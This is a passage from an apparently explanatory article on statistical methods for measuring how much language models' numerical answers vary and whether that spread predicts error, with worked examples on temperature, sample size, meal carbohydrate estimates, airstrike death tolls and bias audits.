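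Piskorz and colleagues don't assume that a model's answers follow a bell curve, partly because the answers may have several peaks. They sample 100 answers per question and estimate seven percentiles. Plotting all the answers is even simpler. If the plot has two peaks, a researcher can report the share of answers in each and read some replies from both to see whether the two groups describe different events.

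### How temperature changes the mean and the spread

Temperature changes the probabilities from which the software draws each token. If pᵢ is the probability of token i at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the sum of the results. This is equivalent to dividing the model's scores by T before converting them to probabilities. Suppose a model can give only three answers, 10, 20 and 40, each a single token, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.6, the exponent is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Raising the probabilities to this power gives 0.315, 0.134 and 0.068. Dividing by their sum, 0.518, gives 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13.

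| Temperature | Probability of 10 | Probability of 20 | Probability of 40 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 16.6 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 19 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 21.1 | 12.1 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduces the standard deviation. It also reduces the mean from 19 to 16.6, because the most probable answer is also the lowest. If 40 were the most probable answer, a lower temperature would raise the mean. The airstrike study used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.6, and a different temperature could have produced different average death tolls.

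The standard deviation of zero at temperature 0 doesn't mean the model is certain, since it gives 20 or 40 half the time at temperature 1. Very high temperatures are also uninformative because they make every token in the vocabulary almost equally likely, whatever the question, as *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) explains. Researchers can't always choose the temperature. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, which Izzard and colleagues used, has a fixed temperature of 1.

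Real answers are also more complicated than the example because a number often takes several tokens. Llama-2-7B, the main model in Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, writes each digit as a separate token, so whether a number is in the tens or the thousands depends on when the model stops adding digits. The software applies the temperature to each token separately, which differs from applying it to whole numbers.

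For example, suppose the first digit of a model's answer is 1 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4. If it is 1, the answer is 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 or 15, all about equally likely. If it is 4, the answer is always 40. The most probable answer is 40, with probability 0.4, while each of the others has a probability of about 0.1. But at temperature 0 the first digit is always 1, so the model never outputs 40.

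### Sampling at several temperatures

No single temperature is best for every model and question. *Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different uncertainty measures separate a model's wrong answers from its right ones. For Falcon-40B, semantic entropy worked best at a temperature of 0.6 on one set of trivia questions and at 0.3 on a set of arithmetic problems. Finding the best temperature requires questions with known answers, and the search must be repeated for every new model.

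The Monte Carlo Temperature method avoids the search for a suitable temperature by using a different one for each reply. With five replies, the temperatures are 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1. The researcher then calculates entropy or another measure from the five replies as usual.

Cecere and colleagues tested Monte Carlo Temperature on four models and four sets of questions. They compared it with the best fixed temperature for each combination of model and question set, which they could identify only because they knew the correct answers. On average, Monte Carlo Temperature scored 3.8% below the best fixed temperature, compared with 5.3% for a fixed temperature that had worked well for other models and questions and 5.9% for a randomly chosen one. The improvement is small, and the answers were sentences rather than numbers.

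The method is also unsuitable for estimating a model's average answer. In the example with 10, 20 and 40, the mean answers at the five temperatures are about 10.1, 13.1, 16.1, 17.9 and 19. Their average is 15.2, which depends on the chosen temperatures as much as on the model. The standard deviation of the five answers also mixes the randomness at each temperature with the differences between temperatures.

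### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

The rounding errors that make answers vary at temperature 0 can change a token only when the two most probable tokens have nearly equal scores, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. A tiny error can reverse the order of 15 and 20 if their probabilities are 0.4000 and 0.3999, but not if they are 0.5 and 0.3.

Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws, makes the draws repeatable but doesn't remove the rounding errors, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that these errors shift the probabilities, so they may also affect answers at higher temperatures. Variation at temperature 0 mainly reflects near-ties between tokens and changes in server load, so it is a poor substitute for the spread at a higher temperature.

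### How many answers are enough?

If the answers are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from n answers is typically off by about 1 / √(2(n − 1)) of its true value. For five answers this is 1/√8, or about 35%. A sample can also miss rare answers. If an answer has a probability of 5%, the chance that it never appears in n samples is 0.95ⁿ.

| Number of answers | Typical error of the standard deviation | Chance of missing an answer with 5% probability |
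|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 77% |
| 10 | 24% | 60% |
| 20 | 16% | 36% |
| 50 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 7% | 0.6% |

Five answers are enough to notice strong disagreement but too few to measure it. Fifty give a reasonable estimate of the standard deviation and will usually include an answer that occurs one time in 20. A researcher needs 299 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one that occurs one time in 100. Skewed distributions need more answers than the table shows, because a few extreme values determine most of the standard deviation. These numbers apply to describing the answers to one prompt, and comparing two prompts may require more.

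Entropy also tends to come out too low in small samples, because the formula leaves out answers that the model could give but hasn't yet. Researchers typically use about ten replies. McCabe and colleagues tested five openly available models and found that the entropy from samples of this size was too low on average, compared with a reference value based on 100 replies and their probabilities.

The number of answers that occur only once helps estimate how many are missing. In the ten-answer example, three answers (10, 30 and 51) occur once. Dividing three by ten suggests that about 30% of further answers would be new numbers. This formula comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species they have not yet observed. A correction based on this estimate raises the entropy from 1.70 to about 2.15. McCabe and colleagues' version made the estimates more accurate in all 20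 combinations of model and question set. *SENECA* (2026) proposes another correction.

Some researchers save money by stopping once the answers agree well enough. Izzard and colleagues require at least five usable answers before stopping. They also collected 50 samples for each of 4,560 food facts to see what they would have missed by stopping early. About 64% of the facts reached the required agreement within 20 samples, but a fifth of these no longer met the requirement after all 50. For prices, the share was more than two-fifths. Similar answers can occur in a row by chance, and a rule that stops at the first such run will make the model look more consistent than it is.

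### Alternatives to asking the same question again

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by whether they vary the output, the wording of the input, the model's parameters, or nothing. Repeated sampling varies only the output, so it captures the randomness in how one model answers one prompt. The following methods either explore the same answers more efficiently or capture a different source of variation.

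| Method | Variation it captures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Plain resampling | random choice among answers to one prompt | only the replies |
| Monte Carlo Temperature | random choice, plus the effect of temperature | an adjustable temperature |
| Beam search | the most probable answers to one prompt | token probabilities |
| Sampling steered away from repeated meanings | less common answers to one prompt | token probabilities and control over the sampling |
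| Varying the wording or role | sensitivity to the prompt | several versions of the prompt |

Plain resampling produces many duplicates when answers are short. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that 30 to 50% of answers with two to four tokens repeated an earlier one. They instead use beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. They weight the resulting distinct answers by probability. With ten candidates per question, this made several uncertainty measures better at identifying poor answers, especially short ones. The advantage was negligible for answers of about seven tokens or more.

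For numbers, beam search can be very efficient or badly wrong. In the example with 10, 20 and 40, a search that keeps three candidates finds every answer with its exact probability, so the mean and standard deviation contain no sampling error. A search that keeps two candidates drops the 40. The remaining weights become 0.625 and 0.375, which lowers the mean from 19 to 13.75 and the standard deviation from 11.4 to 4.8. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that beam search with ten candidates is more accurate than resampling if the candidates cover at least 84% of the total probability. However, their proof concerns a similarity score between 0 and 1. An improbable death toll can differ from the others by thousands, so missing even a small share of the probability can matter.

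Steered sampling takes the opposite approach and favors answers that have not yet appeared. *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (Park and Cho, 2025) does this by lowering the probability of a token if it would make the reply similar in meaning to an earlier one. In a simplified version with the three numbers, suppose the first answer is 10 and the penalty multiplies the probability of another 10 by 1/e, or 0.37. After rescaling, the probability of 10 falls from 0.5 to 0.27, and the probability of 40 rises from 0.2 to 0.29.

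The raw answers would now exaggerate the spread, so Park and Cho weight each one by its original probability divided by its new probability. A second 10 receives a weight of 0.5/0.27, or about 1.9, and a 40 receives about 0.7. On four sets of questions, their method found more distinct meanings than ordinary sampling with the same number of replies. It would need a different similarity measure for death tolls, because testing whether two sentences imply each other doesn't measure how close 100 is to 101.

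All these methods keep the wording fixed. A model may answer 15 every time to one question and 30 every time to a paraphrase, and resampling the first question would never reveal the difference. Varying the wording and the role, for example by addressing the model as a historian or a journalist, can reveal such differences. Some people call this "opinion fuzzing".

The standard deviation of all the answers combines variation among answers to the same wording with variation between wordings. Suppose three wordings produce average death tolls of 12, 20 and 28, and the answers to each wording have a standard deviation of 5. The variance within each wording is 5², or 25. The variance between the three averages is (64 + 0 + 64) / 3, or about 43. The total variance is about 68, so the overall standard deviation is about 8.2, and almost two-thirds of the variance comes from the wording. If each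 average comes from only a few answers, some of the variance between wordings is random too.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures random variation and variation from wording separately. For the first, it uses the standard deviation over ten random seeds with one wording. For the second, it uses the standard deviation over 30 wordings at temperature 0, which largely removes random variation. However, two wordings that produce the same answer at temperature 0 could still have different averages over repeated samples at a higher temperature, and the second measure would miss that difference.

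Whether rewording the prompt or repeating it produces more variation depends on the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original a model's ideas were, and repeated sampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained 4% and repeated sampling 34%. The wordings also have to differ in meaning. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested ways to make models' answers match a known distribution more closely. For the same increase in entropy, changing the prompt's meaning helped about as much as raising the temperature, but changing its spaces and punctuation did not produce this benefit.

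Giving the model a new role can also change the question. A model that answers as an army spokesman may give a lower death toll because it is imitating a spokesman, even if it would give the same number every time in its usual role. Including that answer in the spread would overstate the model's uncertainty about how many people died.

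## Does the spread show how far the model is from the truth?

Someone who asks a model how many people an airstrike killed wants to know how far the answer might be from the real toll. The spread of repeated answers accounts for only part of that distance, often the smaller part.

### The two parts of the error

Let t be the true value, x one answer and m the average of all the answers. The error of one answer is x − t, which equals (x − m) + (m − t). Squaring this sum gives the squares of the two terms plus 2(x − m)(m − t). This last product averages zero over all the answers, because their deviations from their own mean cancel out. What remains is

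mean squared error = (m − t)² + variance

The first term is the square of the systematic error. For the ten invented airstrike answers and a true toll of eight, the systematic error is 12 and its square is 144. The variance is 136.4 if we treat the ten answers as the whole answer distribution and so divide the sum of squared distances from the mean by ten rather than nine. The two terms add up to 280.4, which is also the average squared distance of the answers from eight.

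Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n but leaves the 144 unchanged. The typical error, the square root of the total, is 16.7 deaths for a single answer, 12.6 for an average of ten and 12.1 for an average of 100, and it never falls below 12 however many answers are averaged.

The formula does not link the two terms, so we have to test empirically whether a model's answers to a question are further from the truth when they vary more.

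### Five hundred estimates of the same meal

People with type 1 diabetes estimate the carbohydrates in a meal to decide how much insulin to inject, and too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. Some now ask a language model to make the estimate from a photograph. Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, a 2026 blog post about a preprint by the same author, tests how consistent these estimates are. The author sent 13 photographs of real meals to four models more than 500 times each, 26,904 queries in total. The prompt was adapted from one in iAPS, an open-source automated insulin delivery system. All queries used the lowest available temperature, the setting that controls randomness, so the estimates would probably have varied more at an ordinary temperature.

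| Model | Median coefficient of variation | Median range of estimates, in insulin | Largest range for one photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 0.9 units | 13.6 units |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 2.3 units | 16.6 units |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10.3% | 2.9 units | 16.2 units |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 4.7 units | 42.9 units |

The insulin figures assume one unit per 10 grams of carbohydrate. The largest range came from a photograph of paella, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates ran from 55 to 484 grams. The 42.9-unit range is the difference between the lowest and highest of over 500 answers, so it isn't the error of any single answer. But at least one of those two answers was wrong by 214 grams or more, or about 21 units of insulin, whatever the true amount was.

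A cheese sandwich caused the opposite problem. Its two thick slices of bread each contained 20 grams of carbohydrate, according to the packet, and the cheese added almost none, so the correct answer was 40 grams. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 28 grams in all 510 queries, with a coefficient of variation of 0.3%, or a standard deviation of about 0.08 grams. The standard error was about 0.004 grams, so the average was too low by 12 grams, or more than 3,000 standard errors. In the formula above, the squared systematic error is 144 and the variance is about 0.007.

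Asking the Gemini models would not have exposed the mistake, because both also averaged about 28 grams. All three models may have assumed thinner bread, since two slices with 14 grams each would contain that much, but Diabettech doesn't test this. For this photograph, GPT-5.4 had both the widest spread and the largest error, with an average of 74 grams, but the other three models were also wrong despite their narrow spreads.

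A model can also misidentify a food in the same way hundreds of times. Claude called a Bakewell tart a "Linzer torte" in all 510 queries, and three of the four models always mistook a crema catalana for a crème brûlée. These mistakes don't necessarily make the carbohydrate estimates much worse.

### Is the spread the only reliable signal?

The prompt also asked the models to state their confidence in each food item on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.80 for Claude, 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and 0.91 for both Gemini models. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was −0.01 for Claude and between −0.11 and −0.17 for the others, so confidence accounted for less than 3% of the variation in accuracy for every model. When Claude's confidence was above 0.85, its estimates were off by 17.3 grams on average, compared with 9.1 grams when it was lower. These results come from only 13 meals, and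 repeating the queries doesn't enlarge that sample.

Diabettech concludes that the spread of repeated answers is the "only reliable uncertainty signal". The post doesn't test this claim by reporting a correlation between spread and error, and its own results for the sandwich are a counterexample. Elsewhere, the post acknowledges that a model that gives the same wrong answer 500 times is no more trustworthy than one whose answers vary.

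A comparison of the four models gives mixed support for the idea that a wider spread means a larger error. Five of the meals had reference values from packet labels or weighed portions. Claude, which had the narrowest spread overall, was never off by more than two units of insulin on these meals. But GPT-5.4 was off by more than two units in 37% of queries and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 12%, although GPT-5.4's estimates usually varied less. The comparison is rough because the spreads cover all 13 photographs and the errors cover only five.

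The post's advice to ask three to five times is still useful because taking the median protects the user from rare outliers, even when repeating the question can't show whether the typical answer is right. If 12% of a model's estimates for a meal are far too high, the median of five answers will be far too high only if at least three of them are, which happens less than 2% of the time. But about half the time, none of the five answers will be far too high (0.88⁵ = 0.53), so a narrow spread among them proves little.

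### When agreement predicts a correct answer

Thirteen meals are too few to establish whether spread predicts error. Larger studies have tested this on questions with known answers, mostly by checking whether answers are right, not how far off they are. A common score for an uncertainty measure is the AUC, the probability that the measure assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

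In an early test, *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) asked PaLM, a Google model from 2022, each question once at temperature zero and ten times at temperature 0.5. It compared four measures of confidence: the probability the model assigned to the answer, the number of distinct answers among the ten, the share of the ten that matched the temperature-zero answer, and the model's own judgement of whether the answer was true.

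| Questions | Probability of the answer | Number of distinct answers | Share of matching answers | Model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear search queries | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.712 |
| Trivia | 0.826 | 0.829 | 0.844 | 0.740 |
| Ambiguous search queries | 0.731 | 0.767 | 0.821 | not tested |

Asking repeatedly worked about as well as using the model's probabilities on unambiguous questions, and clearly better on ambiguous ones. Most of the benefit came from the first few answers. On the unambiguous search queries, the score for matching answers was 0.789 with three answers, 0.811 with five and 0.830 with ten.

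Cole and colleagues also measured what share of questions a system could answer if it had to stay at least 80% accurate and could refuse the rest. A version of PaLM trained to follow instructions could answer 52.9% of ambiguous questions when it relied on matching answers and 27.3% when it relied on probabilities.

Arana and colleagues, whose entropy measure the previous section described, tested more recent models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used 130 prompts on each model, making 520 combinations of prompt and model, and took the most common of five answers as the final one for each combination.

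| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers agreed | 381 | 40 | 9.5% |
| At least one differed | 38 | 61 | 61.6% |

Disagreement among the five answers was a strong warning sign of error. If the models had answered only when all five agreed, they would have answered 81% of the prompts, and their accuracy would have risen from about 81% to 90.5%. But all five answers agreed in 40 of the 101 errors, so disagreement could not have flagged them.

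The measure's usefulness depended on the task. Its AUC was 0.963 for instructions with a checkable constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits, but only 0.680 for arithmetic word problems and 0.656 for multiple-choice questions. The word problems are the closest to numerical factual questions because their answers are numbers. However, they require calculation and usually contain all the information needed, while a model asked about an obscure airstrike has to rely on what it remembers.

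*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers and the temperature-zero answer are all the same wrong answer. This is stricter than requiring five samples to agree. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with 90% probability, five samples will all give that answer 59% of the time, but 15 samples will do so only 21% of the time. More samples might therefore have exposed some of the 40 undetected errors. They would not have exposed the error in Claude's sandwich estimate, because even 510 queries produced no answer close to 40.

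### Questions with more than one answer

A wide spread can also occur when a model knows the subject well but the question has several correct answers. Suppose two airstrikes hit the same town on one day, killing 15 and 40 people, and a user asks how many people died in "the airstrike". A model that answers 15 half the time and 40 half the time may know both tolls exactly. If there was only one airstrike and it killed 15 people, the same answers would mean the model is wrong half the time. The entropy of the answers is ln 2, or about 0.69, in both cases.

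Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, express the difference with a reference distribution p\*, which contains the share each answer should have. If p is the model's own distribution, its total uncertainty splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

H(p\*), the entropy of the reference distribution, measures how ambiguous the question is. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p\*ₖ ln(p\*ₖ / pₖ), measures how far the model's distribution is from the reference. With two airstrikes, p\* and the model both assign 0.5 to each toll, so the divergence is zero. With one airstrike, p\* assigns 1 to the answer 15 and the model assigns it 0.5, so the divergence is ln(1 / 0.5), or 0.69.

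Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on the model's answers can distinguish such cases. For any distribution p, the reference might be identical to p, which makes the divergence zero. Or the only correct answer might be the one with the lowest probability under p, which makes the divergence at least ln K, where K is the number of possible answers. More samples don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of p.

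They also tested uncertainty measures on six openly available models. Their score is similar to the AUC, but it shows how well a measure ranks questions by divergence. Semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on trivia questions with one answer. It scored between 0.52 and 0.59, close to chance, on questions with several valid answers, and between 0.57 and 0.67 on ambiguous search queries. Comparing the answers of different models didn't solve the problem, and neither did methods that use a model's internal activations.

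This seems to contradict Cole and colleagues, who found that repetition worked well on ambiguous questions from the same original collection, AmbigQA. But the studies define error differently. Cole and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it fitted any interpretation of the question. Tomov and colleagues wanted the model to give each valid answer as often as the corresponding fact appears in Wikipedia. For the question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the reference shares are 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that always answers "heat" is always right by the first definition but far from this distribution. The near-chance results therefore show that spread is a poor measure of how well a model knows the full range of valid answers, though it might still identify wrong ones.

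Ambiguity can also produce a misleadingly narrow spread. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions. Each set had one question with a single answer, one with several valid answers, and one that lacked necessary information, such as "When was that building constructed?" When information was missing, the three models they tested usually settled on one interpretation and answered confidently instead of asking what was meant. In the example with two airstrikes, a model might answer 40 every time, and its user wouldn't learn about the other attack.

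All the types of uncertainty measure tested worked best when the question had a single answer. But the results also suggest that spread is not the only reliable signal. When the test mixed clear questions with ones that lacked information, asking the model for its confidence was the best method for Qwen 2.5 14B and the second best for Gemma 3 12B. When the test also included questions with several valid answers, measures of agreement often did best.

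### Asking for a range instead

A researcher can also ask the model directly for a range that contains the true number with, say, 90% probability. This takes only one query, and the ranges are easy to check on questions with known answers, where about 90% of them should contain the truth.

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for ranges on estimation questions from Science Olympiad, a school competition. The answers are powers of ten. For example, the answer to how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania is 10¹³. Across several small commercial models, ranges that should have contained the truth 99% of the time did so only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely changed how often the ranges contained the truth. GPT-4o-mini's 90%, 95% and 99% ranges did so in 63%, 59% and 64% of cases.

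The same model's answer distribution was more informative than the ranges it stated. Epstein and colleagues took the probabilities GPT-4o-mini assigned to different integers as the first token of its answer, which roughly match the distribution that many repeated answers would give. They added integers in order of probability until the total reached 90%, 95% or 99%. These sets contained the truth in 85%, 89% and 90% of cases, respectively. Wider ranges contain the truth more often. On a score that also penalises width, the sets did better than the stated ranges at the 95% and 99% levels but worse at 90%.

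To explain the results, they suggest that a model considers only a random slice of the plausible values each time it answers. If each slice covers about 65% of the total probability, a 99% range will contain the truth about 64% of the time. One could correct for this by asking for a 90% range many times and combining the 5th percentile of the lower limits with the 95th percentile of the upper limits. They prove that this converges on the correct range, but only if the model's slices are distributed as the theory assumes.

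Another correction, called conformal prediction, needs no theory of why the model is overconfident. It uses questions with known answers to find out how much wider the ranges should be:

1. The researcher collects 90% ranges for, say, 99 questions with known answers.
2. For each question, they calculate how far the truth lies outside the range. The result is negative if the truth lies inside.
3. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90.
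4. They extend every new range by this amount in both directions. If it is two powers of ten, a range from 10³ to 10⁵ becomes 10¹ to 10⁷.

The corrected ranges contain the truth at least 90% of the time on average, if the new questions are of the same kind as the known ones. The method works equally well if the original range comes from the percentiles of repeated answers. Its main weakness is that it adds the same margin to every question, so easy questions get wider ranges than necessary.

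In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and Andreas asked models for a complete probability distribution for each of 178 statistics. They calculated the statistics from databases on jobs, company finance and health, using combinations of conditions unlikely to appear in any training text. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models chose a type of distribution, such as normal, and specified its centre and width.

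The models' estimates were about as accurate as an estimate based on five randomly chosen people or companies from the database. The distributions were often too narrow. If a normal distribution is well calibrated, about 95% of the true values should lie within two standard deviations of its centre, but for the finance questions, even the best models needed three to cover 80%. Whether wider distributions had larger errors depended mainly on the subject. They did for health, but not reliably for jobs or finance. Changing the temperature, the instructions or the way of asking for the distribution made little difference.

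Neither study compares these ranges with the spread of many complete answers to the same questions, so we can't tell from them which method is better for numerical facts. Both studies show that a stated range needs checking against known answers just as much as a spread does.

### Several estimates in one reply

Asking for several estimates in one reply takes less compute than repeated sampling, but the estimates influence one another, as explained in the first section. In the same November 2026 study, Jhang also tested whether asking for several estimates in one reply makes a model's average answer more accurate. In one experiment, four models answered two sets of questions in four ways. The first set required them to update a probability given new evidence, and the second to combine the success rates of two groups. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

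| Instruction | Updating a probability | Combining two rates |
|---|---|---|
| Give one estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Work through the calculation first | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Give several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Give several estimates and a weight for each | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Using several weighted estimates instead of one doubled the error on the first task and reduced it on the second. However, the reduction was due to one model, Gemma 4 26B, without which the error on the second task would have risen by 2.8 points. Working through the calculation worked best on both tasks, but this is possible only if the question contains the necessary numbers. For example, a death toll can't be calculated from the date and place of an attack.

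Asking for the weights also changed the estimates themselves. On the first task, it raised the error by 2.75 points. When Jhang took a simple average of those same replies, ignoring the weights, the error changed by only 0.05 points, so most of the increase must have come from asking for the weights, not from using them.

Results also differed between models in another experiment. Jhang told the models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the correct answer was 100%. With five weighted estimates instead of one, the error rose by 10.7 points for gpt-oss-120b and fell by 4.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

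None of this shows whether the spread within one reply predicts the error. Jhang explored that question only after seeing the main results and thinks more tests are needed before anyone uses the spread this way.

### When a wide or narrow spread is informative

If a question has one true answer, a wide spread always means that individual answers are unreliable. In the formula at the start of this section, the mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias, which can't be negative, so the typical error of a single answer is at least as large as the standard deviation. If a model's estimates for a meal have a standard deviation of 50 grams, a single estimate is typically off by at least 50 grams, whatever the true amount is.

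The average of widely scattered answers may still be accurate, as it was for Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of daily blood donations. A wide spread is therefore a better reason to distrust a single answer than to distrust the average.

A narrow spread shows that another user who sends the same prompt will probably get a similar number, but it doesn't show how far that number is from the truth. The chance that the number is right depends on how often the model is right about questions of this kind. Arana and colleagues found that all five answers agreed for 91% of the prompts the models got right and for 40% of those they got wrong. Because the models were right about most prompts, 90.5% of the unanimous answers were correct.

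Suppose the same two percentages applied to little-known airstrikes, but the model was right about only 20% of them. Out of 1,000 airstrikes, it would give unanimous correct answers for 182 and unanimous wrong ones for about 317. Only 36% of its unanimous answers would be correct. The real percentages for airstrikes could be better or worse, and a researcher can find out only by asking the model about attacks with well-documented death tolls. Even these may be easier for the model than little-known ones, because they probably appear more often in its training data.

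## How can answers to two versions of a prompt be compared without mistaking noise for bias?

A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so its average answers to two versions of a prompt will nearly always differ a little, even if changing the language or name has no effect. Repeating each question reduces the noise in its average answer but doesn't show whether other questions would produce the same gap. An auditor who counts every repeated answer as separate evidence can easily report a bias that doesn't exist.

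### Why repeated answers are not independent evidence

Suppose a researcher asks about one airstrike 1,000 times in Hebrew and 1,000 times in Arabic, and the Arabic answers are higher on average. The researcher can be confident that the model gives higher numbers in Arabic for this airstrike. But for a claim about airstrikes in general, the sample size is one, because all 2,000 answers are about the same airstrike, and the gap might be reversed for another.

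*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on psychological research on language models, describes the same mistake. If a researcher treats 1,000 replies from one model as if they came from 1,000 people, the confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data) will be far too narrow.

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment from the 1960s. One researcher wants to show that people do better at some task with nouns than with verbs, and another wants to show the reverse. There is no real difference, but each can choose a few words, test many people on them and get a statistically significant result that holds only for those words.

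Names cause the same problem. Seryakov, who wrote the blog post on measurement described in the first section, had earlier tested whether a small Llama model plays poker differently depending on its opponent's name. With one male and one female name, the difference was significant, and the model looked sexist. With five names of each gender and 400 runs per name, the pattern changed. The model played more aggressively against Charlotte and much less aggressively against Emma, so it was reacting to individual names.

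Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used two names per group, which helped them avoid mistaking the effect of one name for a difference between groups. Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. The average difference was 0.133 points on a ten-point scale when the White man was called Greg Baker, but only 0.010 when he was called Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White male name, the result would have looked like a pattern across seven groups. Young and Matthews didn't formally test the difference between the two names, so it could be chance.

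### How uncertain is the average gap?

Suppose a researcher asks N questions under two conditions and repeats each one n times per condition. The true gap for a question is the gap that unlimited repeats would give. Let S be the standard deviation of the true gaps across questions, and W the standard deviation of repeated answers to one prompt. An average of n answers has a variance of W²/n. The measured gap for one question contains two such averages, so its variance across questions is S² + 2W²/n. Averaging over N independent questions divides this by N:

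variance of the average gap = S²/N + 2W²/(Nn)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a more general version for comparing two models, in which W and n can differ between the models.

For example, a study might cover 50 airstrikes, asking about each one 50 times in each language, with S = 0.7 and W = 0.5. These invented values are in natural logarithms of the death toll, so a gap of 0.7 means that the toll is about twice as high in one language as in the other. The first term is 0.49/50 = 0.0098, and the second is 0.5/2,500 = 0.0002. They add up to 0.01, so the standard error is 0.10. Counting only the resampling noise leaves just the second term and gives a standard error of 0.014, which is seven times too small.

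This mistake produces false findings most of the time if the true gaps average zero across all airstrikes. Researchers usually call a result significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which should happen by chance in only 5% of studies. With a standard error of 0.014, the threshold is 0.028. But the average gap in a sample of 50 airstrikes is typically 0.10 away from zero, so it passes the threshold in one direction or the other in 78% of studies.

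| Questions (N) | Repeats per condition (n) | Total requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 0.141 |
| 50 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.104 |
| 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 500 | 50,000 | 0.099 |
| 500 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.034 |

Raising the number of repeats from 50 to 500 reduces the standard error by less than 1%. Spending the original 5,000 requests on 500 airstrikes instead of 50 reduces it by two-thirds. The first few repeats do help, because with a single answer per question, the noise from the answers is about equal to the noise from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on standard benchmarks and found that the noise from single answers was usually the larger of the two.

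In practice, the researcher doesn't need to know S or W. They calculate the gap for each question, take the standard deviation of these N gaps and divide it by √N. In the example, the measured gaps would have a standard deviation of about 0.71, and 0.71/√50 is 0.10.

The smaller figure, 0.014, measures only how much the average would change if the researcher asked about the same 50 airstrikes again. Wang accepts it when only those questions matter, as in a driving test with a published list of questions. Audits are usually meant to support claims that go beyond the specific questions asked.

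*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. Miller recalculated the standard error for a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Treating each passage as one unit raised it from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Ten translations of one question therefore don't count as ten independent questions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to plan their sample size by counting independent units, such as distinct prompts.

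### Pairing by question and by seed

The formula assumes that both conditions use the same questions. If the researcher asked about 50 airstrikes in Hebrew and 50 different ones in Arabic, some of the gap would come from differences between the airstrikes. If the logarithms of the model's average death tolls had a standard deviation of 1 across airstrikes in each language, the standard error would be √(1/50 + 1/50 + 0.0002), or 0.20. Pairing halves it to 0.10, and reaching 0.10 without pairing would take four times as many airstrikes.

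In a comparable example from Wang, which uses a coding test with 164 problems, two models' scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be significantly different without pairing. Pairing and using several answers per problem typically reduce this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

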